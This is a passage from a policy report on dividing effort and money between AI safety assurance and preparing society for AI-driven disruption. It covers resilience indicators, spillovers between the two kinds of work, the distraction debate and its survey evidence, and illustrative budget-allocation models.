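An example with invented numbers shows why combining indicators is difficult. Two regions each face the sudden loss of 20,000 call-centre jobs. Region A pays unemployment benefits within a week but offers little retraining. Region B pays slowly but has many college places and a wider range of employers. Analysts score each region from 0 (worst) to 10 (best).

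| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Low vulnerability | 4 | 6 |
| Coping capacity | 9 | 4 |
| Adaptive capacity | 3 | 8 |
| **Average with equal weights** | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| **Average with 60% on coping, 20% on each of the others** | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| **Average with 60% on adaptive, 20% on each of the others** | 4.4 | 6.8 |

Region A scores higher if coping has the most weight, and Region B does if adaptation has. Both weightings are reasonable, because benefits matter most in the first months and retraining matters more after two years. Averaging also lets strength in one area offset weakness in another, which is doubtful for a worker in Region A whose benefits run out before a college place opens up.

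Data from past shocks could help analysts choose weights, but such data hardly exist for AI. Publishing the separate scores is therefore more useful than publishing the total, because readers can see from Region A's low score for adaptive capacity what needs to improve, but not from the total of 5.3.

### Extending the framework to companies

In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) apply the framework to companies that deploy AI agents. They ask how a company's decisions change the resilience of the society around it. Their 16 indicators include how much an agent may do without human approval, how quickly someone can halt it, and whether the company repairs the harm its agents cause. Most of the indicators come from an existing list of recommended practices for managing the risks of agents. Eight of the 16 concern adaptive capacity,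 so counting how many a company meets would give that category half the weight.

As a trial, Simons and colleagues searched 21 public Microsoft documents and matched 142 excerpts to the indicators. Coverage was strongest for resilience measures that also help sell products, such as verifying agents' identities and defending against cyberattacks. It was weaker for commitments that could cost the company money or expose it to blame, such as disclosing incidents, compensating people harmed, or shutting agents down in an emergency.

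The trial measured what Microsoft discloses, so a company with better publicity could score higher without being safer. Simons and colleagues chose Microsoft partly because it publishes so much, which makes the gaps in its disclosures more informative, though one company cannot represent an industry. They propose checking whether companies that cover more indicators go on to have fewer or milder incidents. No one has done this yet, so we don't know which of the 16 indicators matter.

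### Resilience measures and the evidence for them

Bengio and colleagues sort practical measures by what they do about a shock. The table gives some of their examples.

| Function | Job losses | Cyberattacks | Biological attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist | Monitor skills to identify occupations at risk | Require a second proof of identity at login | Screen orders for dangerous DNA |
| Absorb | Pay unemployment insurance | Isolate infected systems and switch to backups | Detect outbreaks early and quarantine |
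| Recover | Retrain workers | Rebuild systems from offline copies | Use stockpiled medicines and vaccines |
| Adapt | Support lifelong learning | Reward good security and report incidents | Strengthen international rules |

Researchers have found little concrete evidence on how well most measures for preparing societies work against harms from AI. Studies of natural disasters, climate and health suggest that such preparations can reduce vulnerability and improve recovery. Plans for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are still at an early stage.

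One of the few direct successes involves AI used for defence. In 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent, which searches software for unknown flaws, reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one. This is a single case, and attackers can use the same ability to find flaws to exploit.

Governments could get better evidence by piloting measures, as Bengio and colleagues suggest. For example, a ministry could offer a retraining programme in some towns and compare the results with those in other towns. The pilot would show whether the programme helps when a few thousand people lose their jobs, but not how well it would work if millions did, because the retrained workers would then compete with one another for the same vacancies.

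### A different standard of proof

Assurance can stop a dangerous design before anyone uses it. In the braking example, a car with shared causes of failure missed its target by a factor of eleven, so its makers would have to change it before launch. Such a judgment requires a defined system, a stated use and a tolerable rate of failure, and the spread of AI through a society has none of these. Researchers can say that one danger looks more serious than another, or that a country is badly prepared for a particular danger, but they can rarely show that the risk is above or below a set limit.

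A government can still act on such evidence by choosing preparations that help in many possible futures. Suppose it can afford only one of two programmes. Retraining designed for call-centre staff would bring 10 units of benefit if call centres are hit first and nothing otherwise. Faster unemployment payments would bring 5 units whichever sector is hit first. The retraining is the better choice only if the government is more than 50% sure that call centres will be first, and the record of forecasts about social effects gives little reason to be that sure. Faster payments would also help in an ordinary recession, so the money would not be wasted if AI destroyed few jobs.

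This approach works less well for permanent losses. The worst outcome in the model of Stix and colleagues is human extinction, which would leave nobody to cope or recover. Only preventive measures can help, and governments have to choose them with the least evidence, since there is no previous case to learn from.

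## How work on one side helps or hinders the other

A spillover is the help or harm that a unit of work on one side brings to the other. For example, making systems with AI components very safe may help them spread faster and disrupt society sooner. A society that handles disruption badly may also weaken the regulators who keep those systems safe. Four spillovers matter to anyone who funds both kinds of work.

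| Spillover | Direction | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Methods such as hazard analysis, incident reporting and audit carry over | Mostly from assurance to work on disruption | Help |
| Early choices persist | From today's assurance to the safety of later AI | Help if the choices are good, harm if they are bad |
| Assurance speeds adoption | From assurance to disruption | Less time to adapt, but earlier benefits |
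| Disruption and rivalry weaken regulators and safety budgets | From disruption to assurance | Harm, which work on disruption can reduce |

### Methods that carry over

Hazard analysis, which is used to make systems safe, can also help societies prepare for disruption. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika use a rough equation in which risk grows with the hazard, people's exposure to it and their vulnerability, and shrinks with their ability to cope. A chemical plant can reduce risk by using a less dangerous chemical, moving away from houses or giving its workers protective clothing. A town that depends on call centres could attract other employers to reduce its exposure to automation, retrain workers to make them less vulnerable, and pay benefits quickly to help them cope.

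The method needs changing for the most extreme risks. Engineers normally stop once a failure is rare enough to tolerate, but if people lost control of a very advanced AI, they might be unable to cope at all. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore want designers to keep adding "nines" of reliability. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds one nine and cuts the chance of failure to a tenth. Showing that a system has reached 99.9% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, by the 3/n rule, and nobody can safely run even one real trial of losing control.

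*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers and found that much AI safety research already extends ordinary engineering. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled data. Work on systems that learn by trial and error resembled older control engineering. The review covers mainly peer-reviewed work up to November 2023 and leaves out the online forums where people often discuss extreme risks, so it probably makes the field look more conventional than it is.

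Incident reporting carries over less completely to social disruption, because it depends on distinct events. Austin's school district could document Waymo's violations because cameras could film each one. Slow social harms often involve no such event. For example, nobody files a report when a company decides not to advertise a job. Reporting can help with accidents and misuse, but labour statistics are needed to track much of the remaining harm.

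Independent audit works best when an organisation has made a claim that someone can check. METR's reviewers could compare Anthropic's conclusions about risk with its evidence, and an auditor could check whether a company compensates people whom its agents harm. But an auditor could not certify that a country is ready for automation, because there is no agreement on what readiness requires.

Social science methods can also help with assurance. A safety case may depend on a driver watching the road or a nurse questioning a doubtful alert, and only research with people can test whether they will. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Respondents broadly agreed that such research is valuable, but technical researchers tended to value it less and collaborated less across disciplines. The main obstacles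 were shortages of time, money and participants. The study recruited mostly through a conference that brings safety and ethics together, so researchers elsewhere may be less open to these methods.

### Choices made early

Hendrycks and Mazeika also argue that building safety in early is cheaper than adding it later, and that doing so shapes later practice. Many early internet protocols lacked security features, and this still harms users. Some features are impossible to add late, so developers may have to release a product without them. Early research also gives governments methods to use in a crisis. Work on detecting unusual inputs, for example, began years ago, and the methods might be simple and reliable enough for a regulator to require them after a serious accident.

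Hendrycks and Mazeika support the argument with an estimate that about 75% of safety-critical decisions occur early in a system's development. The estimate comes from a 1984 report on buying aircraft and counts decisions, not the harm they prevent. It may also fit general-purpose models poorly, because developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training, when they have already made the early decisions.

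A choice lasts longer when other people build more on it. Waymo began replacing its faulty software for handling school buses within three months, but nobody can replace an internet protocol that quickly because so many devices rely on it. Rules about evidence can last just as long. American reporting rules cover collisions, so safety comparisons of robotaxis still leave out incidents such as a robotaxi blocking an ambulance. Early work on standards and reporting rules is therefore likely to have the most lasting influence, and early mistakes in them can be equally lasting.

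The argument is weakest over long periods. Habits formed while making sure cars are safe may influence how people build much more advanced AI, but nobody can check this yet because no developer has built such a system.

### Assurance and the pace of adoption

Regulators, insurers and customers are more willing to accept a product when there is good evidence that it is safe. Such evidence may therefore speed up adoption and leave displaced workers less time to adjust. For example, a convincing safety case could help Waymo overturn its ban from California's freeways, and its cars would then compete with human drivers for more trips.

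Users do not always wait for assurance, however. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people could download without anyone's approval, gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days of its launch, according to *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025). Users had also contributed more than 5,400 add-on skills. Assurance probably affects the pace of adoption most where a regulator or a legally liable buyer can refuse a product, as with taxis, hospital equipment and aircraft. It may matter much less for the office software that affects many entry-level jobs.

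The freeway ban shows that a safety failure can stop a service, but not how many more people would use a product if it were assured. A government that promotes assurance to increase use can only guess at the size of that effect without testing it. To test it, the government could pay for the assurance of some firms' AI tools and compare adoption with that of similar firms.

Some people object that safety work creates a false sense of security and so leads companies to release models earlier. Hendrycks and Mazeika replied in 2022 that many companies had no credible safety effort, though they agreed that the field should guard against false confidence. That reply is dated now that leading developers publish long risk reports. A reader could easily take such a report as proof of safety, even when reviewers such as METR find its argument inadequate.

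Research described as safety work can also make AI more capable. *Safetywashing* (2024) points out that scores on some safety tests rise with a model's general abilities. A team that improves such a score by making the model more capable may bring disruption closer without making the model any safer than it would have become anyway. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that researchers measure how each method affects both safety and general ability. In their example, more accurate image classifiers tend to be better at detecting unusual images, but researchers can also improve detection without changing accuracy much.

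Faster adoption also prevents more injuries if robotaxis crash less often than human drivers. Assurance can also make adoption more orderly. A safety case covers a stated operating domain, so a company that follows it has to expand in steps, with new evidence for each city or type of road. A labour ministry could treat each application to expand as advance notice and prepare support for the drivers it would affect.

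### What disruption does to regulators and safety budgets

Assurance depends on people who have the time, money and authority to delay a product. Hendrycks and Mazeika list competition, pressure to produce and the resources of safety teams among the factors that determine whether a system is safe. All three affected Uber's test car in 2018, if accounts of its disabled emergency brake are right.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) analyses competition with a mathematical model of the "safety tax", the performance a developer gives up to make its AI safer. If a government subsidises a weaker developer so that it nearly catches up with the leader, a high safety tax gives both a stronger incentive to cut corners on safety. If the tax is low, both keep their safety standards even when their abilities are similar. The model therefore suggests that engineers who lower the safety tax also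 make rivalry less dangerous, which is another way for assurance to help with disruption. Similarly, in the race between two states described earlier, both kept their checks once cutting them brought only a small lead.

Rivalry can influence regulators directly. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that he feared it would burden the state's AI companies and hinder innovation in a competitive global market. He also objected that the bill overlooked smaller, specialised models.

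Disruption at home might have a similar effect. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harm AI already does to politics and society can magnify larger dangers. For example, if automation reduced income tax revenue, a government might employ fewer inspectors, and a public that distrusted its officials might ignore their warnings. These steps are plausible, but the case for them is based on reasoning and single episodes such as the veto, not on records of regulators' staff or budgets.

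Disruption can also increase the demand for oversight. Fear of job losses helped win support for the Minneapolis ordinance on licensed drivers. But rules that people support for economic reasons may do little for safety. For example, a driver who has nothing to do for hours is likely to stop paying attention.

### The distraction argument

The two kinds of work may also compete for money, people and attention. In the best-known version of this worry, critics argue that warnings about existential risk draw attention and resources away from the harms AI already does. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords similarly called fears of extinction exaggerated and said they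 must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe.

The argument is partly about fairness. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the fear of "deferred justice", in which people harmed by biased software today must wait until others have dealt with speculative dangers. The argument is also about power, because if technology executives lead the discussion, they can present themselves as responsible by warning about future systems while avoiding rules on the products they sell now.

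Swoboda and his co-authors break down the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. According to the argument, such talk distracts people by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy, leading companies to frame the debate around the future, and leading politicians to write laws about future AI. The paper examines whether each of these four effects exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

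It finds little support for most of the steps. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment, and executives were already powerful. Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in the same period as the veto, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. But these measures show only that politicians did not ignore present harms. They might have done more if nobody had been talking about extinction. One of the paper's authors also works at the Future of Life Institute, which has long campaigned on extreme risks.

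Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible. For instance, a team worried about bias in current AI systems might spend its time removing prejudice from training data. A team worried about runaway AI might think this work doesn't reduce the risk it cares about.

In an earlier reply, *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, the AI safety researcher Krakovna (2018) considered funding, researchers and media attention separately. She argued that donors to long-term work, such as Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, were unlikely to fund anything that would not apply to advanced AI. She therefore described funding for the two kinds of work as "two growing pies that don't overlap very much". She also thought the long-term field was too small to draw many researchers away from near-term work, and that it attracted people with different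 motives. She did see a problem with media attention, because alarmist articles had done so much harm that she would have been happy for journalists to stop writing about superintelligence.

This was a reasonable description of a small field that relied on a few donors with firm preferences, but it does not apply to a government institute that pays for both kinds of work from one budget. If the institute hires another safety engineer, it cannot spend that salary on a labour economist.

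The distraction dispute also separates present harms from future catastrophe, which only partly matches the division between assurance and work on disruption. The distraction argument counts job loss as a present harm, although it is a form of disruption, and engineers can use assurance to reduce the risk of a future catastrophe. Evidence about distraction therefore shows whether concern about present harms can coexist with concern about future catastrophe, but it does not directly measure whether assurance and work on disruption compete.

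### What survey experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each group read five headlines with short introductions about either existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, except for a control group, which read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that only the topic would differ between groups.

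The table shows the main effects of the headlines about existential risk. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and the adjusted p-value corrects for the many hypotheses tested. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| Rating | Experiment | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | February | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
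| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | June | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential risk. The only sign that they distracted people from immediate harms was the fall in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger June experiment. In June, people in every group still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

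This is good evidence that a few headlines do not distract people from present harms, though years of news coverage might have a different effect. The experiments measured opinions and support for petitions and policies, not how legislators spend their time or how funders divide their money. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes limited her claim to saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

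Critics who worry about institutions can accept the experiments' result and keep their argument. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, says that the experiments leave open what happens to agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

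If the two sets of concerns compete for public attention, the nearer harms may have the advantage. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that people become more concerned about AI when messages deal with harms close to their lives, such as lost jobs and damaged mental health. They say campaigns centred on existential risk have not mobilised people for long. Some of the researchers work for a foundation that campaigns on AI, so they have a practical interest in which messages work. Their result suggests work on job losses may win public support more easily than work on extinction, although both kinds of work concern disruption.

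### Two research communities that rarely meet

Two studies have measured how far AI ethics research has split from AI safety research. These fields correspond only roughly to work on disruption and assurance. Ethics researchers study how AI affects working conditions, but they also check whether particular products are biased. Safety research covers both extinction and how to make a classifier reliable in fog.

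Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, using keywords and a language model, and kept 6,442 on safety or ethics. They mapped who had written papers with whom. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one community.

Other results in the study make the split look less severe. About half of those repeat authors had work that matched keywords from both fields. Co-author links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher within five steps, modestly below the 21.5% found when the labels were random. Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact depends on a few well-connected people, because the top 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the communities. But the figure was 52.9% with random labels, so most of this dependence comes from how researchers collaborate in general.

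For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics and half from AI safety, and had an AI model score how much each one engaged with the other field and combined ideas from both. The model classed 95.4% as disengaged. Of the other 163 papers, 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side without much discussion, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 attacked the other field's approach. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mentioned the other field.

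The exact share is uncertain. When the researchers scored 272 of the papers themselves, their scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores. The label "disengaged" sounds more hostile than it is, since a paper about faulty sensors has no particular reason to discuss fairness. Open attacks made up less than 1% of the papers.

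Neither study measured competition for money, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that they did not examine funding. Two groups that never meet may still apply for the same grants. The studies do suggest that useful spillovers are being lost. About a fifth of the disengaged papers dealt with making models robust, but none of the 59 papers that tried to connect the fields did. Only six papers that engaged with the other field discussed how AI systems that are safe individually can fail together. That problem matters both to engineers assuring the safety of a team of agents and to governments worried about many firms relying on one model.

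Contact between the two sides would also expose conflicts between safeguards. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups. A team that measured only toxicity would miss this bias and count the result as an improvement.

### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

People who disagree about which risks matter most can still support the same policy. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) propose that people concerned with near-term problems and those concerned with long-term ones use a legal idea called an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on a decision without agreeing on why it is right. Judges do this when they agree on who should win a case but have different theories of the law.

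Crash researchers and a drivers' union could both support a rule requiring every robotaxi company to publish its driverless mileage in each city, without agreeing on whether crashes or lost jobs are the greater problem. The rule would let researchers calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors as well as for Waymo. The union could use the same figures to test whether drivers' incomes fall where fleets grow.

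Stix and Maas acknowledge that such an agreement is brittle, because a change in circumstances can remove one side's reason for supporting it. Once the crash rates were well established, for example, the researchers might let the mileage rule lapse while the union still needed it. They also acknowledge that the agreement may be a stopgap that ends a debate too early. If the groups never discuss their reasons, they will be no better prepared for a decision on which they cannot both get what they want, such as how many robotaxis a city should allow.

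The last weakness is that people may agree on vague principles instead of policies. A commentary in Tech Policy Press criticises a recent open letter on AI for this. Executives and co-founders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among those who signed it, but the letter calls for action by everyone "without assigning a specific obligation to anyone". The mileage rule would avoid this because it gives a specific duty to particular companies, though they would also have a clear reason to oppose it.

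## How to divide a budget between the two

People who support both kinds of work for different reasons still have to decide how much money each receives. A simple model with illustrative numbers can show what the answer depends on. In the model, a government institute has 100 million to divide between assurance (the "near-term" side) and preparing for disruption (the "long-term" side).

### Where the weights come from

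Funders often compare problems by their scale, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, written by a charity that gives career advice, defines the three so that they multiply to give the value of extra money:

good done per extra dollar = scale × tractability × neglectedness

Scale is how much better the world would be if someone solved the whole problem. Tractability (80,000 Hours calls it "solvability") is the fraction of the problem that doubling the resources spent on it would solve. Neglectedness reflects how little others already spend on the problem. An extra million adds 10% to the resources of a field that has 10 million, but only 0.1% to those of a field that has 1 billion.

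In the model, each side's weight is its scale times its tractability. Suppose that solving disruption would do six times as much good as making every AI system safe, but that doubling the effort on disruption would solve only half as large a fraction of the problem as doubling the effort on assurance. If assurance has a weight of 1, disruption has a weight of 6 × ½ = 3. The model accounts for neglectedness later, through the amount already spent, so also raising the weight of a neglected side would count its neglect twice.

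The weights also depend on how broadly the analyst defines each problem. 80,000 Hours warns that a well-chosen narrow problem, such as malaria, tends to look better than a broad one, such as global health. Comparing "pedestrian detectors in robotaxis" with "the disruption of society" could favour the detectors only because they are the narrower problem.

The benefits of both sides also need a common unit. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) describes how the American funder Open Philanthropy compares benefits in its work on global health and poverty. It values doubling one person's income for a year at about $35,000, whatever the person earned before, and converts years of healthy life into the same unit. This method requires the costs and outcomes of different projects to be similar enough to compare. Assurance mostly prevents injuries, while work on disruption may protect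 elections or a country's tax revenue. There is no agreed rate for converting between these benefits, so a weight of 3 is largely a judgement.

### How diminishing returns set the split

Even if preparing for disruption gets a weight of 3 against 1, it should not necessarily get all the money, because funders take the best opportunities first and each further million usually does less good than the one before. Oehlsen's rule is to keep moving money to the area where the next dollar does more good, until the next dollar does equal good in both.

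A common assumption is that returns are logarithmic, meaning that every doubling of spending adds the same benefit. An example by the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, quoted in a discussion of *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, shows why this might happen. In it, a field has 100 equally valuable problems. The easiest costs 1 unit to solve, and each one after that costs 5% more than the one before. Solving the first 50 costs about 209 units, and solving the other 50 costs about 2,400.

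If the institute spends x million on assurance, its total benefit with logarithmic returns is

ln x + 3 ln(100 − x).

Another million adds about 1/x if it goes to assurance and 3/(100 − x) if it goes to disruption. The best split makes these equal:

1/x = 3/(100 − x), so 100 − x = 3x and x = 25.

The institute spends 25 million on assurance and 75 million on disruption. With logarithmic returns, each side's share of the budget always equals its share of the total weight.

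In this model, moderate errors in dividing the budget do little harm. An even split of the full budget does as much good as the best split of 88 million, and a split of 10 and 90 does as much as the best split of 91 million. The institute therefore gains little from arguing at length over whether assurance should get 25 million or 30 million.

Returns may diminish faster or slower than this. Suppose the value of the next million is the side's weight divided by spending to the power e, so that a higher e means returns fall off faster. Making the two values equal gives

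disruption spending ÷ assurance spending = 3^(1/e).

| Rate e | Value of the next million once spending has doubled | Assurance (million) | Disruption (million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 77% of its earlier value | 5 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 10 | 90 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 50% | 25 | 75 |
| 2 | 25% | 37 | 63 |

When returns fall slowly, the side with the larger weight stays the better choice for longer and gets more of the money. Two people who agree on the weights but not on how fast returns fall could therefore disagree about whether assurance should get 5 million or 37 million.

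The evidence on e is thin. Open Philanthropy used 0.375 for the charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, but it tends to assume logarithmic returns for grantmaking, according to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*. A value of about 0.38 means that 10% more spending lowers the value of the next dollar by 3.8%, as *Against much financial risk tolerance* explains. For research, Cotton-Barratt notes that the number of new drugs approved in the United States each year has stayed roughly level while spending has risen exponentially, which is consistent with logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt also cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields and a square-root pattern (e = 0.5) in new ones. But the study counted first-rate contributors, which may be a poor measure of progress. If the study's findings are right, returns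 to research on AI's disruptive effects, a young field, may diminish more slowly than returns to safety engineering.

The best division also depends on what other funders spend. *Fund Causes Open Phil Underfunds (Instead of Your Most Preferred Causes)* argues that a donor should try to improve the overall division of everyone's spending, not just the donor's own. Suppose others already spend 30 million on assurance and 10 million on disruption. The institute's 100 million brings the total to 140 million. With the same weights and logarithmic returns, the best division of that total is 35 million for assurance and 105 million for disruption, so the institute should spend 5 million on assurance and 95 million on disruption.

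### Adding spillovers

So far the model treats the two sides as separate. Suppose instead that each million spent on assurance also does as much to prepare for disruption as s million spent on that preparation directly. Shared methods might make s positive, and faster adoption might make it negative.

If the institute spends x on assurance, the effective effort on disruption is

(100 − x) + s·x = 100 − (1 − s)x.

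With logarithmic returns, the institute maximises

ln x + 3 ln(100 − (1 − s)x).

Setting the gain from another million of assurance equal to the loss on the other side gives

1/x = 3(1 − s) ÷ (100 − (1 − s)x)

100 − (1 − s)x = 3(1 − s)x

x = 25/(1 − s).

Spending on assurance rises to about 36 million if s is 0.3 and falls to about 19 million if s is −0.3. Once s reaches 0.75, the whole budget goes to assurance. The effective effort on disruption is 75 million in every case. With a positive spillover, part of that effort comes from assurance spending, so the institute can spend less on disruption directly and put the saving into assurance. With a negative spillover, assurance spending reduces the effective effort, and the institute has to spend more on disruption to compensate.

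The sign of the spillover can matter as much as the weights. Without spillover, the institute would choose 36 million for assurance if disruption had a weight of 1.8, and 19 million if it had a weight of 4.2. Changing s from 0.3 to −0.3 therefore changes the split as much as more than doubling the weight of disruption. An institute that spent 36 million believing s was 0.3 when it was −0.3 would waste the equivalent of about 9 million.

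Evidence about real spillovers is too weak to estimate s or even to tell whether it is positive or negative. If 0.3 and −0.3 are equally likely, the best choice is about 24 million, almost the same as when spillovers are ignored. Learning the true value before deciding would be worth about 1.5 million to the institute, so it should not pay more than that for a study of s unless other funders would also use the result.

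Work on disruption can also help assurance, for instance if it protects a safety regulator's budget. Suppose each million spent on disruption does as much good for assurance as 0.1 million spent directly on assurance. If s is 0.3, assurance spending then falls from 36 million to 27 million. This small spillover has a large effect because it comes from the larger budget and adds to the smaller one.

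The institute can also influence s by choosing its projects. Krakovna named two research topics that matter for both present and future systems: interpretability, which studies how a model arrives at its outputs, and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. Helping a company sell a product sooner is more likely to have a negative spillover. Because spillover varies between projects, the institute would do better to estimate s for each large project than to use a single value for all assurance.

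### Expert ratings as a source of weights

An institute could ask experts for the weights. The most detailed attempt to rank technical research of this kind is by O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*. They listed 105 areas of research on the reliability and security of AI, and asked specialists to rate areas they knew on two statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

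- Importance: solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability: an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

They multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25. The table shows some of the results.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Ratings of importance |
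|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.3 | 3 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.2 | 3 |
| Overseeing and monitoring agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.7 | 9 |
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.6 | 16 |
| Securing the supply chain for AI software and hardware | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.7 | 7 |
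| Controlling access to models and hardening their interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.1 | 4 |

Practical testing and monitoring ranked much higher than theory. Research on how several agents interact also ranked highly, which fits later findings that teams of agents can behave worse than one agent. Several kinds of security work were rated very important but scored low on tractability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these need larger programmes lasting several years, so the ranking might change if the budget in the question were more than $10 million.

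O'Brien and colleagues had a small sample, 53 of the 515 researchers they invited. Only three people rated the area that scored highest for importance, and 29 areas had too few ratings to rank. Respondents rated areas they knew, so some were probably judging their own work. Only one of those who gave their background worked mainly in government. The respondents answered between December 2024 and March 2025, before AI agents could do much of what they can do now.

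An institute that uses the scores as weights in the model faces larger problems. The scale records only how strongly people agree, so an area rated 5 might be ten times as important as one rated 4, rather than 25% more important. The tractability question also asks about extra money, so the answers probably already reflect how much others spend, and the model would count neglectedness twice.

An institute cannot use the survey to weigh assurance against work on disruption. O'Brien and colleagues left out governance and research on social factors, which make up much of the work on disruption, and their threshold for severe harm excludes a single robotaxi crash. The ratings could help the institute choose technical projects once it has decided how much to spend on them. To compare the two sides, it would need a new survey of engineers and social scientists that covered both and collected answers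 as ratios, such as how many times more good one side would do than the other.

### When to do the work

The model also assumes that it doesn't matter when the work is done. In a 2014 essay, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that timing can change the value of work on existential risk by a factor of ten or more. His main reason for waiting is "nearsightedness", the difficulty of seeing distant problems clearly. Someone might spend a decade making one type of AI safer, then learn that a different risk mattered more or that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

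Ord gives four reasons to do some work early. Correcting a programme's direction helps more the sooner it happens. Training brings benefits for longer if people receive it at the start of their careers. Recruitment can compound, because recruits bring in others. Some research also has to be done in sequence, so adding staff at the end cannot make up for a late start. Ord concludes that people should first work on strategy, skills and growth, and leave most research on specific risks until later.

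That advice relied on having plenty of time. Ord used a survey of experts whose median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040, then about 25 years away. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in 2026, Ord gives a median of 2038 for AI that transforms the world, which is 12 years away. His 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years, so a plan for any single date would probably be wrong.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gives another reason to act early. If advanced AI arrives soon, fewer people will have worked on its risks by then, so with diminishing returns each person's work counts for more. Cotton-Barratt compared extra work for AI arriving within 20 years with extra work for AI arriving 20 to 70 years away, using median guesses from colleagues in Oxford. They thought the early case 0.22 times as likely as the late one. Work on it was 1.5 times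 as well aimed, because its shape was easier to see, and the late problem would eventually receive ten times the resources. The ratio of values is

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3,

so work for the early case was about three times as valuable, although the early case was much less likely. A second calculation assumed that work done now attracts more work later, and it made work for the late case about 1.5 times as valuable. The guesses varied enormously. Multiplying the lowest answers for the first calculation gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt drew the modest conclusion that neither kind of work is hundreds of times better than the other, and that a portfolio should contain both.

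A funder that can save money has to choose how quickly to spend it. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who tries to maximise the chance that AGI turns out well. Each year the funder can invest its money or spend it on research and on influence over AI developers. Both kinds of spending have diminishing returns, and the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so money does the most good in the middle of the curve.

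The best rate of spending was usually between 5% and 35% of the funder's capital each year. The highest and lowest rates were both for AGI that was hard to make safe, with the highest when it was likely around 2030 and the lowest when it was likely around 2050. Cook and Corlouer estimated that donors in the effective altruism movement were spending at most 3% a year. A funder also did better if it recognised AGI shortly before it arrived and could still spend some of its savings. Spending 10% of its money in the last six months before AGI raised its result by 36%.

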